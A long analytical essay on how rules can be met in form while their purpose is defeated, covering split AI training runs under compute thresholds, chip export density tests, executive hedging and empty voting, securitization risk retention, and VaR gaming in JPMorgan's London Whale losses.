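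The laws are less clear when two developers split the training. Suppose one company trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and another continues training it with 5 × 10²⁵. The result is a frontier model because the total, 1.2 × 10²⁶, passes the threshold. But a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A court could count the original run toward the second company's total, or it could find that neither company had used enough.

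New York's definition of a "person" includes a group acting in concert, so companies that coordinated would probably count as one developer. SB 53 doesn't define the word. Both laws define affiliates as companies under common control, but mention them only in their revenue calculations. Neither explicitly requires a developer to include the compute of its sister companies.

Neither law mentions distillation or synthetic data, although New York's originally covered distillation. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, which covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. She signed an amendment removing this provision in March 2026.

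The provision had an advantage over the EU's method because it depended on where a model came from, so nobody had to add up the parent's compute. An early New York State Senate print of the bill limited the provision to student models with abilities similar or equivalent to the parent's, so it would not have covered every small model that learned something from a large one. The same print required courts to disregard corporate formalities if affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability. The amended act's section on violations has no such clause.

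California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify.

### How chip export rules dealt with splitting

The US government faced a similar problem with hardware. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower connections. The department also worried that buyers could get the same total performance from more, smaller chips, because the limits applied to each chip separately.

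In October 2023 the US Commerce Department dropped the connection test from its chip export rule and added a test of performance density, which is a chip's performance score divided by its area. The rule restricts chips that score at least 4,800, and also those that score at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Suppose a chip scores 5,000 and has an area of 800 mm², so its density is 6.25. If a manufacturer makes two chips of half the size instead, each scores 2,500 but still has a density of 6.25, so the rule covers them too. The score includes all the processing units on an integrated circuit, so dividing the circuit internally doesn't lower it.

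The density test works because splitting a chip changes its performance but not the ratio of performance to area. A training run has no obvious equivalent of area, so AI laws have to add up the parts instead. A drawback of the density test is that it restricts some chips for being efficient even if their individual performance is modest. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for China case by case for some chips above the limits, instead of presuming refusal. This made some licences easier to get but didn't change how the department measures chips.

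### Detecting a divided training run

A rule that counts the parts of a split training run together is of little use if nobody can detect the parts. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose that cloud companies look for split training runs among their customers' jobs. The term "compute structuring" comes from structuring, the offence of splitting cash deposits to avoid reporting requirements.

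In their proposal, the cloud company records each job's total operations, its speed, and how fast its machines exchange data. It flags a job as possible training if any of these exceeds a set level. The level for total operations is well below the legal threshold; they suggest 10²⁴ for a threshold of 10²⁶. The system then adds up each customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined operations or speed is too high, somebody inspects the customer.

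The limit on speed is there to make a hidden run too slow to be worthwhile. Seferis and Fist want such a run to take at least three years, or about 9.5 × 10⁷ seconds. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, that means a limit of

10²⁶ / (9.5 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

In an example from the Commission's guidelines, an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, the limit corresponds to roughly 2,100 chips.

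They also consider customers who disguise training as something else, such as a weather simulation. A customer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training requires, so the job would still exceed the limits.

The argument depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can run frontier training.
- These companies can record the necessary measurements without reading customers' code or data.
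- They can verify who their customers are.
- They share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator.
- Developers want to finish a new frontier model within about 18 months.

Information sharing looks like the weakest of these. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that it is only partly in place and that governments would have to cooperate to establish it. Without it, each cloud company sees only its own part of a run. The system also groups jobs by customer, so it has to detect when several customers are really one. A developer with its own data centres isn't a cloud customer and would need separate monitoring.

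False alarms could also be a problem, because a company that serves a popular chatbot might use 2,100 chips without training anything. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections because they expect only a handful of companies to be involved, but that reason becomes less convincing as more companies run large numbers of chips.

They didn't test the method on real workloads, and they note that the public data on cloud jobs doesn't resemble frontier training. They also admit that it would fail in one case, when training is split into almost independent parts that exchange very little data. The demonstrations they cite reduced communication about 500-fold, but only for models with up to a billion parameters. By 2026, researchers had applied distributed training to much larger models, so this exception matters more than it did when they wrote.

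However, the EU's rules count all the parts of a run, wherever they take place. A developer that hid some parts would be concealing a violation rather than complying vacuously. Better monitoring could catch that developer, but it wouldn't help with distillation, where a developer can stay below the threshold while reporting everything honestly.

### Does less compute mean less capability?

One reply is that a developer can't avoid the threshold without giving up capability. If the developer really uses less compute, it gets a weaker model, and there is no reason for the law to cover that model. Splitting doesn't change this unless the parts end up in one model, because ten separate models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP each are not equivalent to one trained with 10²⁵.

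This is a good reply as long as developers use the same methods. It is much weaker for distillation, because the student model benefits from compute that isn't counted toward its total. The student is usually less capable than its parent. If the parent is on the EU market, its provider has already had to assess the parent's risks, but that assessment may not help much if a different company makes the student and releases it with fewer safeguards.

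Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by using more compute on each question, for example by letting the model reason for longer or try several answers and choose the best. The EU's count leaves this compute out because it covers work that enhances a model before deployment. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ considerably in what they can do. Every question needs the extra compute, which limits how widely people can use a model in this way, but a small number of these answers could be enough for a serious misuse.

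Developers can also fall below the threshold without splitting training, because training methods improve. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in late 2026.

Whether this makes the threshold too high or too low depends on the law's purpose. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and 2023-level abilities no longer qualify. By that standard the threshold is now too low, and Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were about to pass it. If the aim is to prevent a particular harm, such as help with making a biological weapon, the threshold becomes too high as smaller training runs produce the dangerous ability. In SB 53, the California Legislature found that models behind the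 frontier may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

### Should the threshold apply to the company?

A law could instead impose duties on developers based on their revenue or total spending. Splitting a training run changes neither, so it wouldn't help a developer avoid those duties.

New York's original RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how an amendment replaced this test with one based on revenue. Like California, New York now sets the threshold at $500 million a year and includes the revenue of affiliates. Both states define an affiliate by control rather than by percentage of shares, so an "orphan subsidiary" of the kind McBarnet described would probably count as one.

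But in both states, the revenue test only determines which frontier developers count as "large frontier developers", the group with the fullest duties. A company with no model above 10²⁶ isn't a frontier developer, so it has no duties under these rules, however large it is.

Revenue also determines who can be fined. In both states, the civil penalties for failing to publish a report or disclose an incident apply only to large frontier developers. A new company with billions of dollars of investment but little revenue could train a model above the compute threshold and owe the state a report, but face no penalty under those provisions for failing to provide it.

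A threshold on a company's total training compute would cover most splitting within the company, and it would count both a parent model and its student. But it would also cover companies that train many harmless models, and it would miss a small company that distils or modifies someone else's model. New York's original spending test was similar, but it added up only spending on frontier models, so smaller runs would not have counted. A law that applied when either the model or the company passed a threshold would be harder to avoid than one that required both. It would also mean more paperwork for companies whose models pose little risk.

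### Has any developer split a training run to avoid a threshold?

Neither Seferis and Fist nor the Commission's guidelines name a developer that has split training to avoid a threshold. This is weak evidence that none has, because outsiders rarely see how much compute a developer used, and the Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026. Researchers could look for an unusual number of models just below a threshold, but they would need reliable estimates of training compute.

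The largest developers have little reason to split training. According to SB 53, the major ones already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and a fine of $1 million is small next to the cost of a frontier training run. A smaller company whose planned model would only just exceed 10²⁵ FLOP has more to gain, because complying with the EU's testing and security duties would be a larger share of its costs. But it can avoid the automatic duties without splitting, by training for slightly less time and releasing a model that is almost as capable.

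## How can someone hold a required position without bearing its risk?

A developer splits a training run to keep a count below a maximum. Many financial rules instead require someone to hold a minimum amount of an asset, so that the holder loses money when others do and has a reason to take care. The holder can get around such a rule by hedging, as the executive in the first section did when she bet against her company's shares.

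*Balancing the Scales* (Mishra, 2024) reports that nearly three-quarters of the companies in the S&P 500 index require their executives to hold shares worth at least six times their base salary. US regulators have a similar rule for firms that bundle loans and sell them to investors. These firms generally have to keep 5% of the credit risk, which is the risk that borrowers won't repay. Similarly, company law usually gives shareholders one vote per share because those who vote for a bad decision then lose money on their shares.

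### A hedge that costs nothing

Suppose an executive must hold 10,000 of her company's shares, which trade at $100. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike, and a call option gives the right to buy one at the strike. She buys 10,000 puts and sells 10,000 calls, all with a strike of $100 and all exercisable on the same date a year from now.

If the share price falls to $60, each put is worth $40, because it lets her sell a $60 share for $100. If the price rises to $140, the owners of the calls can buy shares from her for $100 each, $40 less than they are worth.

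| Share price on the date | Shares | Puts she bought | Calls she sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $600,000 | $400,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| $100 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| $140 | $1,400,000 | $0 | −$400,000 | $1,000,000 |

The total is $1 million at any other price too. If S is the share price on the date and K is the strike, then

S + max(K − S, 0) − max(S − K, 0) = K

This also fixes what the hedge costs. With zero interest and no dividends, a package that is certain to pay $100 in a year must cost $100 today, because at $98 anyone could buy it and make a riskless $2. So if S₀ is today's share price, P the price of a put and C the price of a call,

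S₀ + P − C = K

This relation is called put-call parity. Here S₀ and K are both $100, so P equals C, and the money she gets for the calls pays for the puts.

At an interest rate of r, the package costs K/(1 + r) today. At 4% that is $96.15, so each call sells for $3.85 more than a put costs, and the executive receives about $38,500 when she sets up the hedge. She ends the year as rich as if she had sold her shares and put the money in a bank. But she still owns 10,000 shares, so she meets the requirement and can vote them.

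Executives often leave a gap between the two strikes, which makes the hedge a collar. In an example from *The New Vote Buying* (Hu and Black, 2006), a share trades at $50 and the collar keeps the executive's outcome between $45 and $60. In proportion, a collar on shares at $100 has a floor of $90 and a cap of $120. Our executive would then lose $100,000 instead of $400,000 if the price fell to $60, and gain $200,000 instead of $400,000 if it rose to $140. In a "zero-cost" collar, the money from selling the calls covers the cost of the puts. GlobalCapital's *Introduction To Collar Analytics* explains that a higher floor then requires a lower cap, because puts with a higher strike cost more.

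### Why a rule on one holding doesn't fix exposure

Let h be the number of shares she holds and z her position in other contracts, measured in shares and negative when she bets against the company. Her exposure is

e = h + z

The rule sets a minimum for h but does not restrict z. Suppose that without the rule, she would choose to bear the risk of 2,000 shares. If she has to hold 10,000, she bets against 8,000. If the board raises the requirement to 20,000, she bets against 18,000. Her exposure is 2,000 shares each time, so when hedging costs nothing, the requirement has no effect on the risk she bears.

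Banning options would not help much. Her puts and calls together pay $100 minus the share price, per share. If interest rates are zero, she could get the same payoff with a forward contract to sell 10,000 shares for $100 each in a year, or by borrowing 10,000 shares and selling them today. She could also use an equity swap, in which she pays a bank any gains on her shares, and the bank covers any losses and pays her a fixed or floating rate of interest. Copying a payoff with other contracts is called replication. Wherever replication is possible, a rule on one holding can't by itself determine the holder's exposure.

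Insiders can easily switch from one hedging contract to another, as they did after US tax law changed in 1997. Until then, an executive could use an equity swap to shed the risk of her shares and put off paying tax on them. The new law treated the swap as a sale, which made the tax due at once. *Insiders' Use of Hedging Instruments*, a preliminary paper by Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy (2009), reports that most insiders then turned to other hedges with better tax treatment.

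Hedging can be expensive. The bank on the other side of the contract takes on the risk she sheds, and it usually protects itself by borrowing shares and selling them. If few shares are available to borrow, as with many small companies, the bank will charge more or refuse. She also can't easily hedge her job or her reputation, both of which may suffer if the company does badly. So a requirement to hold shares can still have some effect, but how much depends on the market for hedges as well as the number of shares.

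### What insiders did with their hedges

In 1994 Lorne Weil, the chief executive of Autotote, arranged a swap with Bankers Trust on 500,000 of his shares, worth $13.4 million. The bank took any gain or loss in the share price and paid him interest at two percentage points below LIBOR, then a standard rate for loans between banks. The stated purpose was to diversify his wealth. The shares then fell 20%, so the swap saved him about $2.7 million. According to Bettis and his co-authors, the deal helped start an industry.

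Bettis, Bizjak and Lemmon (2001) published the first systematic figures in *Managerial Ownership, Incentive Contracting, and the Use of Zero-Cost Collars*. They found that the insiders who used collars and swaps were generally high-ranking, and that the deals reduced their effective ownership by about 25% on average. Hu and Black add that executives who used collars covered 36% of their holdings. Effective ownership fell by less than 36% because a collar leaves some exposure between the floor and the cap.

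These averages cover only insiders who hedged, so they don't measure how much exposure executives in general had given up. They also don't show that anyone defeated an ownership requirement. For example, an executive who must hold 10,000 shares, owns 50,000 and hedges 15,000 still bears the risk of 35,000.

The 2009 paper covers more than 2,000 hedges by over 1,000 insiders between 1996 and 2006. Besides collars and swaps, it includes two other instruments. In a prepaid variable forward, the insider receives cash now and promises to deliver shares later, with the number depending on the price. In an exchange fund, insiders from different companies pool their shares, and each gets a stake in the pool. The returns below are for 250 trading days, about a year, relative to those of companies of similar size in the same industry.

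| Hedge | Share of ownership hedged | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collar | 31% | +40% | −22% |
| Prepaid forward | 28% | +17% | −8% |
| Exchange fund | 9% | +37% | +11% |

A year after insiders set up their collars, the share price was below the floor in 52% of cases. Companies whose insiders used collars or forwards were also more likely to restate their earnings and face shareholder lawsuits. Bettis and colleagues conclude that insiders used these hedges at least partly because they knew something bad was coming. If insiders mainly wanted to reduce their risk, there should have been more hedging at companies with volatile share prices, but the study didn't find this. In *Why Do Insiders Hedge Their Ownership?*, Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy (2015) similarly suggest that insiders seem to time collars and forwards strategically, and to use exchange funds mainly to diversify.

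The hedge itself might also have caused the falls in price by hurting the company, since an executive who has hedged has less reason to work hard or turn down bad projects. The returns can't separate the two explanations. Exchange funds are a poor comparison because insiders put only 9% of their ownership into them, which left their incentives mostly intact, and because the funds can take months to set up, which makes them a poor way to trade on news.

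If insiders foresaw the falls, a ban on hedging would mostly have stopped them from passing their losses to somebody else, but if the hedges caused some of the falls, a ban would have made the companies better run. The evidence that insiders foresaw the falls is fairly good, and much stronger than the evidence that hedging made executives run their companies worse.

### Votes without a stake

An investor who wants votes without risk can use the same hedges. Hu and Black call the result "empty voting", which means holding substantially more votes than economic interest in the company.

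Their main example is Perry, a hedge fund that owned 7 million shares of King Pharmaceuticals. In 2004 another drug company, Mylan, agreed to buy King at a high price. Perry would make $28 million if the merger went through, but Mylan's shareholders had to approve it, and Mylan's share price had dropped sharply on the news. Perry bought 9.9% of Mylan, which made it the largest shareholder, and cancelled the risk with equity swaps and other hedges. Its position in Mylan was

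votes: 9.9%
economic interest: 9.9% − 9.9% = 0

Counting its King shares, Perry's interest in Mylan was negative, because it gained more the more Mylan overpaid.

Because Perry had hedged its Mylan shares, no loss to Mylan was large enough to change its vote. If it had held the shares unhedged and still stood to gain the $28 million, it would have had a reason to vote against the merger if the deal reduced Mylan's value by more than about $283 million, since its 9.9% share of the loss would then have exceeded its gain.

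Carl Icahn, a large Mylan shareholder who opposed the merger, sued. He alleged that Perry and other funds together held 19% of the votes with no economic interest. Mylan then abandoned the purchase because of accounting problems at King, so nobody found out whether the empty votes would have decided the outcome.

In a 2002 fight for control of the Australian retailer Coles Myer, the investor Solomon Lew owned 3% of the shares and acquired another 4%, which he hedged by buying puts and selling calls. The executive in the table above used the same package to keep a required holding, while Lew wanted votes.

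Someone can also hold voting shares without bearing their risk by borrowing them, because under a standard share loan the borrower gets the votes while the lender keeps the gains and losses. A company counts votes according to who holds its shares on a set day, the record date. Laxey Partners, a fund with about 1% of the property company British Land, borrowed almost 42 million shares just before the record date in 2002 and voted more than 9% of the company's shares in favour of breaking it up.

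Investors can also hold the economic interest without the votes. New Zealand required holders of 5% of a company's shares to disclose their stake. Perry used swaps to get a 16% economic interest in a company called Rubicon without disclosing it. When an election of directors came up, Perry ended the swaps and acquired the shares its dealers held to hedge them. Not disclosing the interest turned out to be lawful. Like the developers in the last section, Perry stayed under a threshold by holding what it wanted in a form the rule didn't count.

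Hu and Black found more than twenty confirmed or rumoured cases, nearly all since 2002, in which investors' votes did not match their economic interest. The true number could be much higher, because disclosure rules rarely covered these positions. They therefore proposed better disclosure first, with limits on voting rights as a possible later step. It is less clear from these cases how much harm empty voting does. Hu and Black cite studies finding that companies were worth less when insiders had more votes than economic interest, but a gap that lasts for years may affect a company differently from one that a hedge fund creates for a single vote.

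### A ban on hedging, with exceptions

In securitization, a lender bundles loans and sells investors claims on the repayments. It then loses little if the borrowers default, so it has less reason to check them. To counter this, the US 5% rule makes the sponsor of the deal keep part of the risk. On $1 billion of loans, a sponsor that keeps 5% of every class of claim bears $2 million of a $40 million loss. It can instead keep a bottom slice worth 5% of the deal, which takes the first losses, and would then bear all $40 million.

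A sponsor with $50 million at stake has an obvious reason to hedge, and section 246.12 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) forbids it. The ban covers any security, derivative or agreement that meets two conditions:

- its payments are materially related to the credit risk of the retained claims or of the loans behind them
- it reduces the sponsor's exposure to that risk in any way

This wording deals with replication much better than a list of forbidden contracts would, because it also bans new contracts that have the same effect. The ban applies to the sponsor's affiliates and to the entity that issues the claims as well, so the sponsor can't have one of them hold the hedge.

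The rule also restricts borrowing, because some loans work like a put. Suppose the sponsor borrows $45 million against its $50 million stake, and the lender's only remedy is to take the stake. If the stake becomes worthless, the sponsor hands it over and keeps the $45 million, so it loses only $5 million. The rule therefore lets the sponsor pledge the stake only for a loan it must repay in full, whatever the stake is worth.

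There are two main exceptions. Sponsors may hedge interest-rate and currency risk, which they can't reduce by checking borrowers more carefully. They may also bet against a broad index of securitized loans, as long as each class of claims from the deal makes up at most 10% of the index and all the sponsor's deals together make up at most 20%.

These caps stop the index from replacing a direct hedge. If the sponsor's claims make up 10% of the index, a $50 million bet against the index contains only $5 million against those claims. Cancelling the whole stake would take a $500 million bet, which would leave the sponsor with a $450 million bet against other companies' loans. But loans tend to go bad together in a recession, so even a $50 million bet could then offset a good part of the sponsor's losses. It would do little for a sponsor whose loans did worse than everyone else's. The caps seem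 sensible if the aim is careful lending, but a regulator who also wanted sponsors to worry about the whole market would find them too generous.

The ban ends before most deals do. For loans other than residential mortgages, it generally ends after two years or when borrowers and the issuing entity have each repaid about two-thirds of what they owed, whichever comes last. For residential mortgages, it ends after five years or when borrowers have repaid three-quarters, whichever is later, but always within seven years. A lender that expects its residential mortgages to fail in year eight can therefore hedge before they do.

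Sponsors of commercial mortgage deals can also sell the bottom slice openly to one or two outside buyers. The buyers must pay in cash, review every loan beforehand and not borrow the money from the sponsor or anyone else involved in the deal. The hedging ban then applies to them, and they can't resell the slice for five years. The sponsor loses its exposure, but the buyers who take it on have examined the loans, whereas a secret hedge could pass the risk to a bank that had never looked at them.

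The ban's effect is hard to measure. The 5% requirement and the hedging ban belong to the same regulation, so a change in lending standards after it took effect wouldn't show how much the ban contributed. Comparing deals subject to the rule with exempt ones doesn't solve this, because the main exemption for home loans covers mortgages that meet separate legal standards, and these would probably default less often anyway. A sponsor that breaks the ban also has a strong reason to hide it.

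### Promises and disclosure

European Union banking law requires banks to pay part of their senior staff's bonuses in shares or similar instruments, and to defer part of the bonuses. Staff must also promise not to use personal hedging or insurance to undermine the link between their pay and the bank's risks. This covers any hedge or insurance with that effect, whatever the type of contract. But a bank can't easily see what its employees buy through other firms, so it relies largely on their honesty.

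The United States regulates hedging by company insiders through disclosure. *Disclosure of Hedging by Employees, Officers and Directors* (2019), a rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, requires a company to describe its policies on whether employees and directors may hedge its shares, including which people and which kinds of hedge the policies cover. If it has no policy, it must disclose that or state that it generally permits hedging. The SEC stressed that companies do not have to have a policy.

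The Senate committee behind the law said the rule was meant to show shareholders whether executives could get around requirements to hold stock for the long term. Shareholders receive the information shortly before they elect directors, so they can vote against a board that permits hedging.

Officers and directors already had to report their own hedges within two business days. But in their 2009 paper, Bettis and colleagues found that most of these reports appeared in footnotes, which made the hedges much harder to notice than ordinary sales. The 2019 rule adds information about policies but doesn't make individual trades easier to find.

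Most large companies now go further than the SEC requires. Mishra reports that nearly 96% of S&P 500 companies and nearly 85% of companies in the broader Russell 3000 ban hedging of their shares, counting only bans that have no exceptions and apply to a broad group of people. Fewer S&P 500 companies, 73.5%, have equally strict bans on pledging shares as collateral, although a pledge can work as a hedge if the lender's only claim is on the shares.

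The disclosure rule may not be the cause of this, because bans on hedging had long been common by 2024, and investors and the firms that advise them on voting had also pressed for them. The percentages also don't show that executives hedge less. Researchers could test this by counting the hedges that insiders reported before and after their companies adopted a ban, though an insider willing to break the ban might also fail to report the trade.

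In November 2026 the SEC proposed to cut back much of what companies must disclose about executive pay. The proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), doesn't list Item 407, which contains the hedging disclosure requirement, among the rules it would amend. The proposal isn't final, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the existing requirements remain in force.

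### The case for permitting some hedges

An executive with most of her wealth in one company may be too cautious. Suppose a project is equally likely to raise the share price by $40 or lower it by $30. Shareholders who own many companies would want her to go ahead, because the average result is a gain of $5 a share. But with 10,000 shares she could lose $300,000, so she might refuse. If she hedged 9,000 of them, she could gain $40,000 or lose $30,000, and she would probably accept. Hu and Black think insider hedging may reduce this conflict with shareholders, but they worry that it also lets insiders keep voting control at little risk.

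However, the executive's incentives depend on the form of the hedge. If she hedges all her shares with the puts and calls from the table, she has no financial reason to prefer a good project to a bad one. A collar can be worse, because it can give her a financial reason to choose a bad project. Suppose she uses the collar with a floor of $90 and a cap of $120, and a project is equally likely to raise the share price from $100 to $120 or lower it to $60. Shareholders lose $10 a share on average. The executive ends up with either $1.2 million or $900,000, an average gain of $50,000, because the collar lets her keep the whole rise but covers most of the fall. Without the hedge, she would have lost $100,000 on average and turned the project down.

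Bettis and colleagues mention that a board might also allow hedges because overpriced shares can distort an executive's behaviour. If most of her wealth depends on a price she knows is too high, she has a reason to keep it there, perhaps by hiding bad news. A hedge reduces that temptation, but it also passes the coming loss to somebody who doesn't know the price is too high, which is hard to defend.

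A board that thinks its executive bears too much risk could require her to hold fewer shares. Requiring 1,000 shares and banning hedges on them gives her the same exposure as requiring 10,000 and letting her hedge 9,000, and it lets shareholders see how much risk she bears. This is a strong argument against permitting hedges on required holdings. It is weaker for shares that an executive owns beyond the requirement, such as a founder's stake, which she may not want to sell because she would owe tax or lose control of the company.

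The exceptions in the 5% rule suggest a way to allow some hedging even of required holdings, which is to let executives hedge against falls in the whole market. An executive can influence her company's performance but has very little influence over the stock market. Suppose she bets against a broad index, and the bet is as large as her shareholding. If the market then falls 20% and her shares fall 30%, the bet covers 20 points of the loss and leaves her with the other 10. She would still lose money whenever her company did worse than the market, which is presumably the purpose of the ownership requirement.

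## How can a bank meet a risk limit while its positions grow?

Unlike the ownership rules in the last section, which counted an executive's shares without subtracting her hedge, banks' risk limits take hedges into account. This is sensible because a hedged bank bears less risk. But hedges are rarely perfect, and if a bank's model overstates how well two positions cancel, the bank can increase both and report that its risk has hardly changed.

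Value at risk (VaR) is the loss a bank should exceed only with some small probability over a given period. If a trading desk has a one-day 99% VaR of $1 million, it should lose more than $1 million on about one trading day in a hundred. The bank calculates VaR for the whole portfolio, so gains on one position cancel losses on another.

Regulators use risk-weighted assets (RWA) to decide how much capital a bank needs. Capital is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. In the simplest version, $100 of corporate loans counts as $100 of RWA, $100 of government bonds counts as zero, and the bank needs capital worth at least 8% of the total. For trading positions, large banks can calculate the required capital with models such as VaR, then multiply it by 12.5 (1/0.08) to get RWA, so positions that cancel in the model also cancel in RWA.

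### Two large positions with less reported risk than a small one

Suppose a trader sells $20 million of insurance against defaults by companies in an index. The $20 million is called the notional amount. Daily changes in the position's value have a standard deviation of 1% of the notional amount, or $0.2 million. If these changes follow a bell curve, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations, or $0.47 million.

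A second trader sells $100 million of insurance on the same index and buys $100 million on a similar one. Each position has a standard deviation of $1 million. If ρ is the correlation between them, the standard deviation of the pair, in millions, is

√(1 + 1 − 2ρ)

With ρ = 0.99, this is 0.14 and the VaR is $0.33 million. The second trader has ten times the first trader's gross position but reports about 30% less risk.

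| Correlation | VaR of the $20 million position | VaR of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $0.47 million | $0.33 million |
| 0.80 | $0.47 million | $1.47 million |
| 0 | $0.47 million | $3.29 million |

Under a VaR limit of $1 million, the second trader could increase each side to about $300 million. If the correlation then fell to 0.8, the VaR would be $4.4 million.

The bank has to estimate the correlation from past prices, and markets that moved together in quiet times may not do so in a crisis. A trader who chooses the pairs with the best record of moving together will also pick some that did so only by chance, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

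### JPMorgan and the London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit insurance, like that in the example, meant to pay off if companies got into trouble. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale A* (Zeissler, Ikeda and Metrick, 2014) begins in December 2011, when the bank's chief executive and chief financial officer told the CIO to shrink this portfolio during 2012. They wanted to lower the bank's RWA before stricter rules arrived.

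The fullest public account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The traders expected that lowering risk-weighted assets (RWA) by selling risky positions would cost around half a billion dollars, so they instead sold more insurance on financially strong companies to offset the insurance they had bought on weaker ones. The new positions also earned premiums, which helped pay for the old ones.

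The portfolio's net notional amount grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. The two sides didn't move together as the traders had hoped, and the portfolio lost money on both. It was also too big to sell quickly. Other traders had noticed that somebody was dominating the market, and any attempt to get out would have moved prices against the bank. A one-day VaR measures how far prices might move in a day, but it leaves out the effect of the bank's own selling.

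The loss reached at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year. According to *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss* (2013), the bank blamed it, in its own review, on a misguided attempt to reduce risk-weighted assets (RWA) while keeping the portfolio profitable.

In January 2012 the CIO's positions also pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for several days. According to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the bank raised the limit temporarily because it expected a lower figure from the new VaR model it was about to introduce for the CIO. At the end of the month the new model cut the CIO's VaR from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not reduced their positions.

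Part of that fall came from a spreadsheet error. The bank's review found that the spreadsheet had divided a change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which probably halved the estimated volatility. In May the bank went back to the old model, and its figure for the CIO's average first-quarter VaR rose from $67 million to $129 million.

### Vacuous compliance, open breach and mismarking

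In the London Whale case, a popular example of a bank gaming its risk limits, only some of what the traders and managers did was vacuous compliance.

The traders tried to lower risk-weighted assets (RWA) by adding offsetting positions, which would avoid the cost of selling. They had nothing to hide if the offset counted in the model. But the Senate subcommittee found that the strategy raised RWA as well as the portfolio's size and risk.

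The new VaR model fits vacuous compliance more closely. It brought the bank back under its limit, with official approval, while the positions kept growing. The bank didn't need an offsetting trade because it had changed how it measured risk. It is disputed whether the staff involved wanted a more accurate model or just a lower number, but compliance can be vacuous regardless of purpose.

The CIO also broke its limits openly. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. One limit capped the loss from a small rise in the cost of credit insurance, and by mid-April the CIO had exceeded it by more than 1,000%. Managers saw reports of the breaches and mostly allowed the trading to continue or raised the limits.

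Separately, the CIO's traders mismarked their positions. They had to value them every day, and had usually used the midpoint between the prices at which dealers would buy and sell. In late January they began choosing more favourable prices, which hid $432 million of losses by mid-March. The bank at first defended the values because they lay within the range of dealers' prices. In July, after its investigators found evidence that the traders had not been trying to value the positions honestly, it dropped that defence and cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million.

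A better measure of the positions would have helped with the first two problems but not with the others. In February, one of the bank's models for extreme losses estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. This was very close to the actual loss, but a senior risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". The case is therefore good evidence that offsetting positions can grow under a risk limit, but it gives little reason to think that a different limit would have stopped these traders.

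### Why a VaR limit can make the worst losses larger

Even with a perfect model and honest traders, VaR has a second weakness because it depends on where the worst 1% of outcomes begins, not on how bad those outcomes are.

Suppose a trader sells insurance that earns $1 million in premiums but has a 0.9% chance of losing $100 million. The trade makes money 99.1% of the time, so its 99% VaR shows no loss. If the trader sells ten times as much, the possible loss grows to $1 billion and the VaR still shows none. Several desks could each hold a trade like this and report no risk, although together they would lose money more than 1% of the time, because VaR is not subadditive.

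Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), asked what an investor who simply wants the best mix of risk and return would do under a VaR limit. They proved that the best plan divides the possible outcomes into three groups:

- In good outcomes, the investor bears the market's ups and downs as usual.
- In moderately bad ones, she insures herself so that her wealth stays exactly at the floor set by the limit.
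- In the very worst, up to the permitted probability, she has no insurance.

Insurance against a crash costs a lot relative to its chance of paying out, because everybody wants money in a crash. The limit lets her wealth fall below the floor 1% of the time and doesn't restrict when, so she saves the most by leaving the crashes uninsured. She still insures against moderately bad outcomes, and pays for it by accepting less wealth in both the good outcomes and the worst ones.

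For example, an investor has $100 and would keep 1.6 times her wealth in stocks if she had no limit. Her limit requires her to finish the year with at least $90 in 99% of cases. The figures below follow from the values behind one of Basak and Shapiro's graphs, including a 5% interest rate.

| | No limit | 99% VaR limit of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing below $90 | 28% | 1% |
| 99% VaR | $55 | $10 |
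| Most she can have in the worst 1% | $45 | $40 |
| Average wealth in the worst 1% | $40 | $35 |
| Average shortfall below $90, over all cases | $5.10 | $0.55 |

The limit cuts her VaR by more than four-fifths but makes her about $5 poorer in the worst 1% of cases. She also never finishes with between $40 and $90.

The last row shows that her average shortfall falls by almost nine-tenths, because she now avoids the common, moderate losses. The limit works very well if the goal is to make losses less frequent. But regulators mainly want to prevent bank failures in a crisis, when the limit makes losses larger. The increase was modest in the cases that Basak and Shapiro tabulated, with losses in the worst outcomes between 1% and 10% larger under a VaR limit than with no limit.

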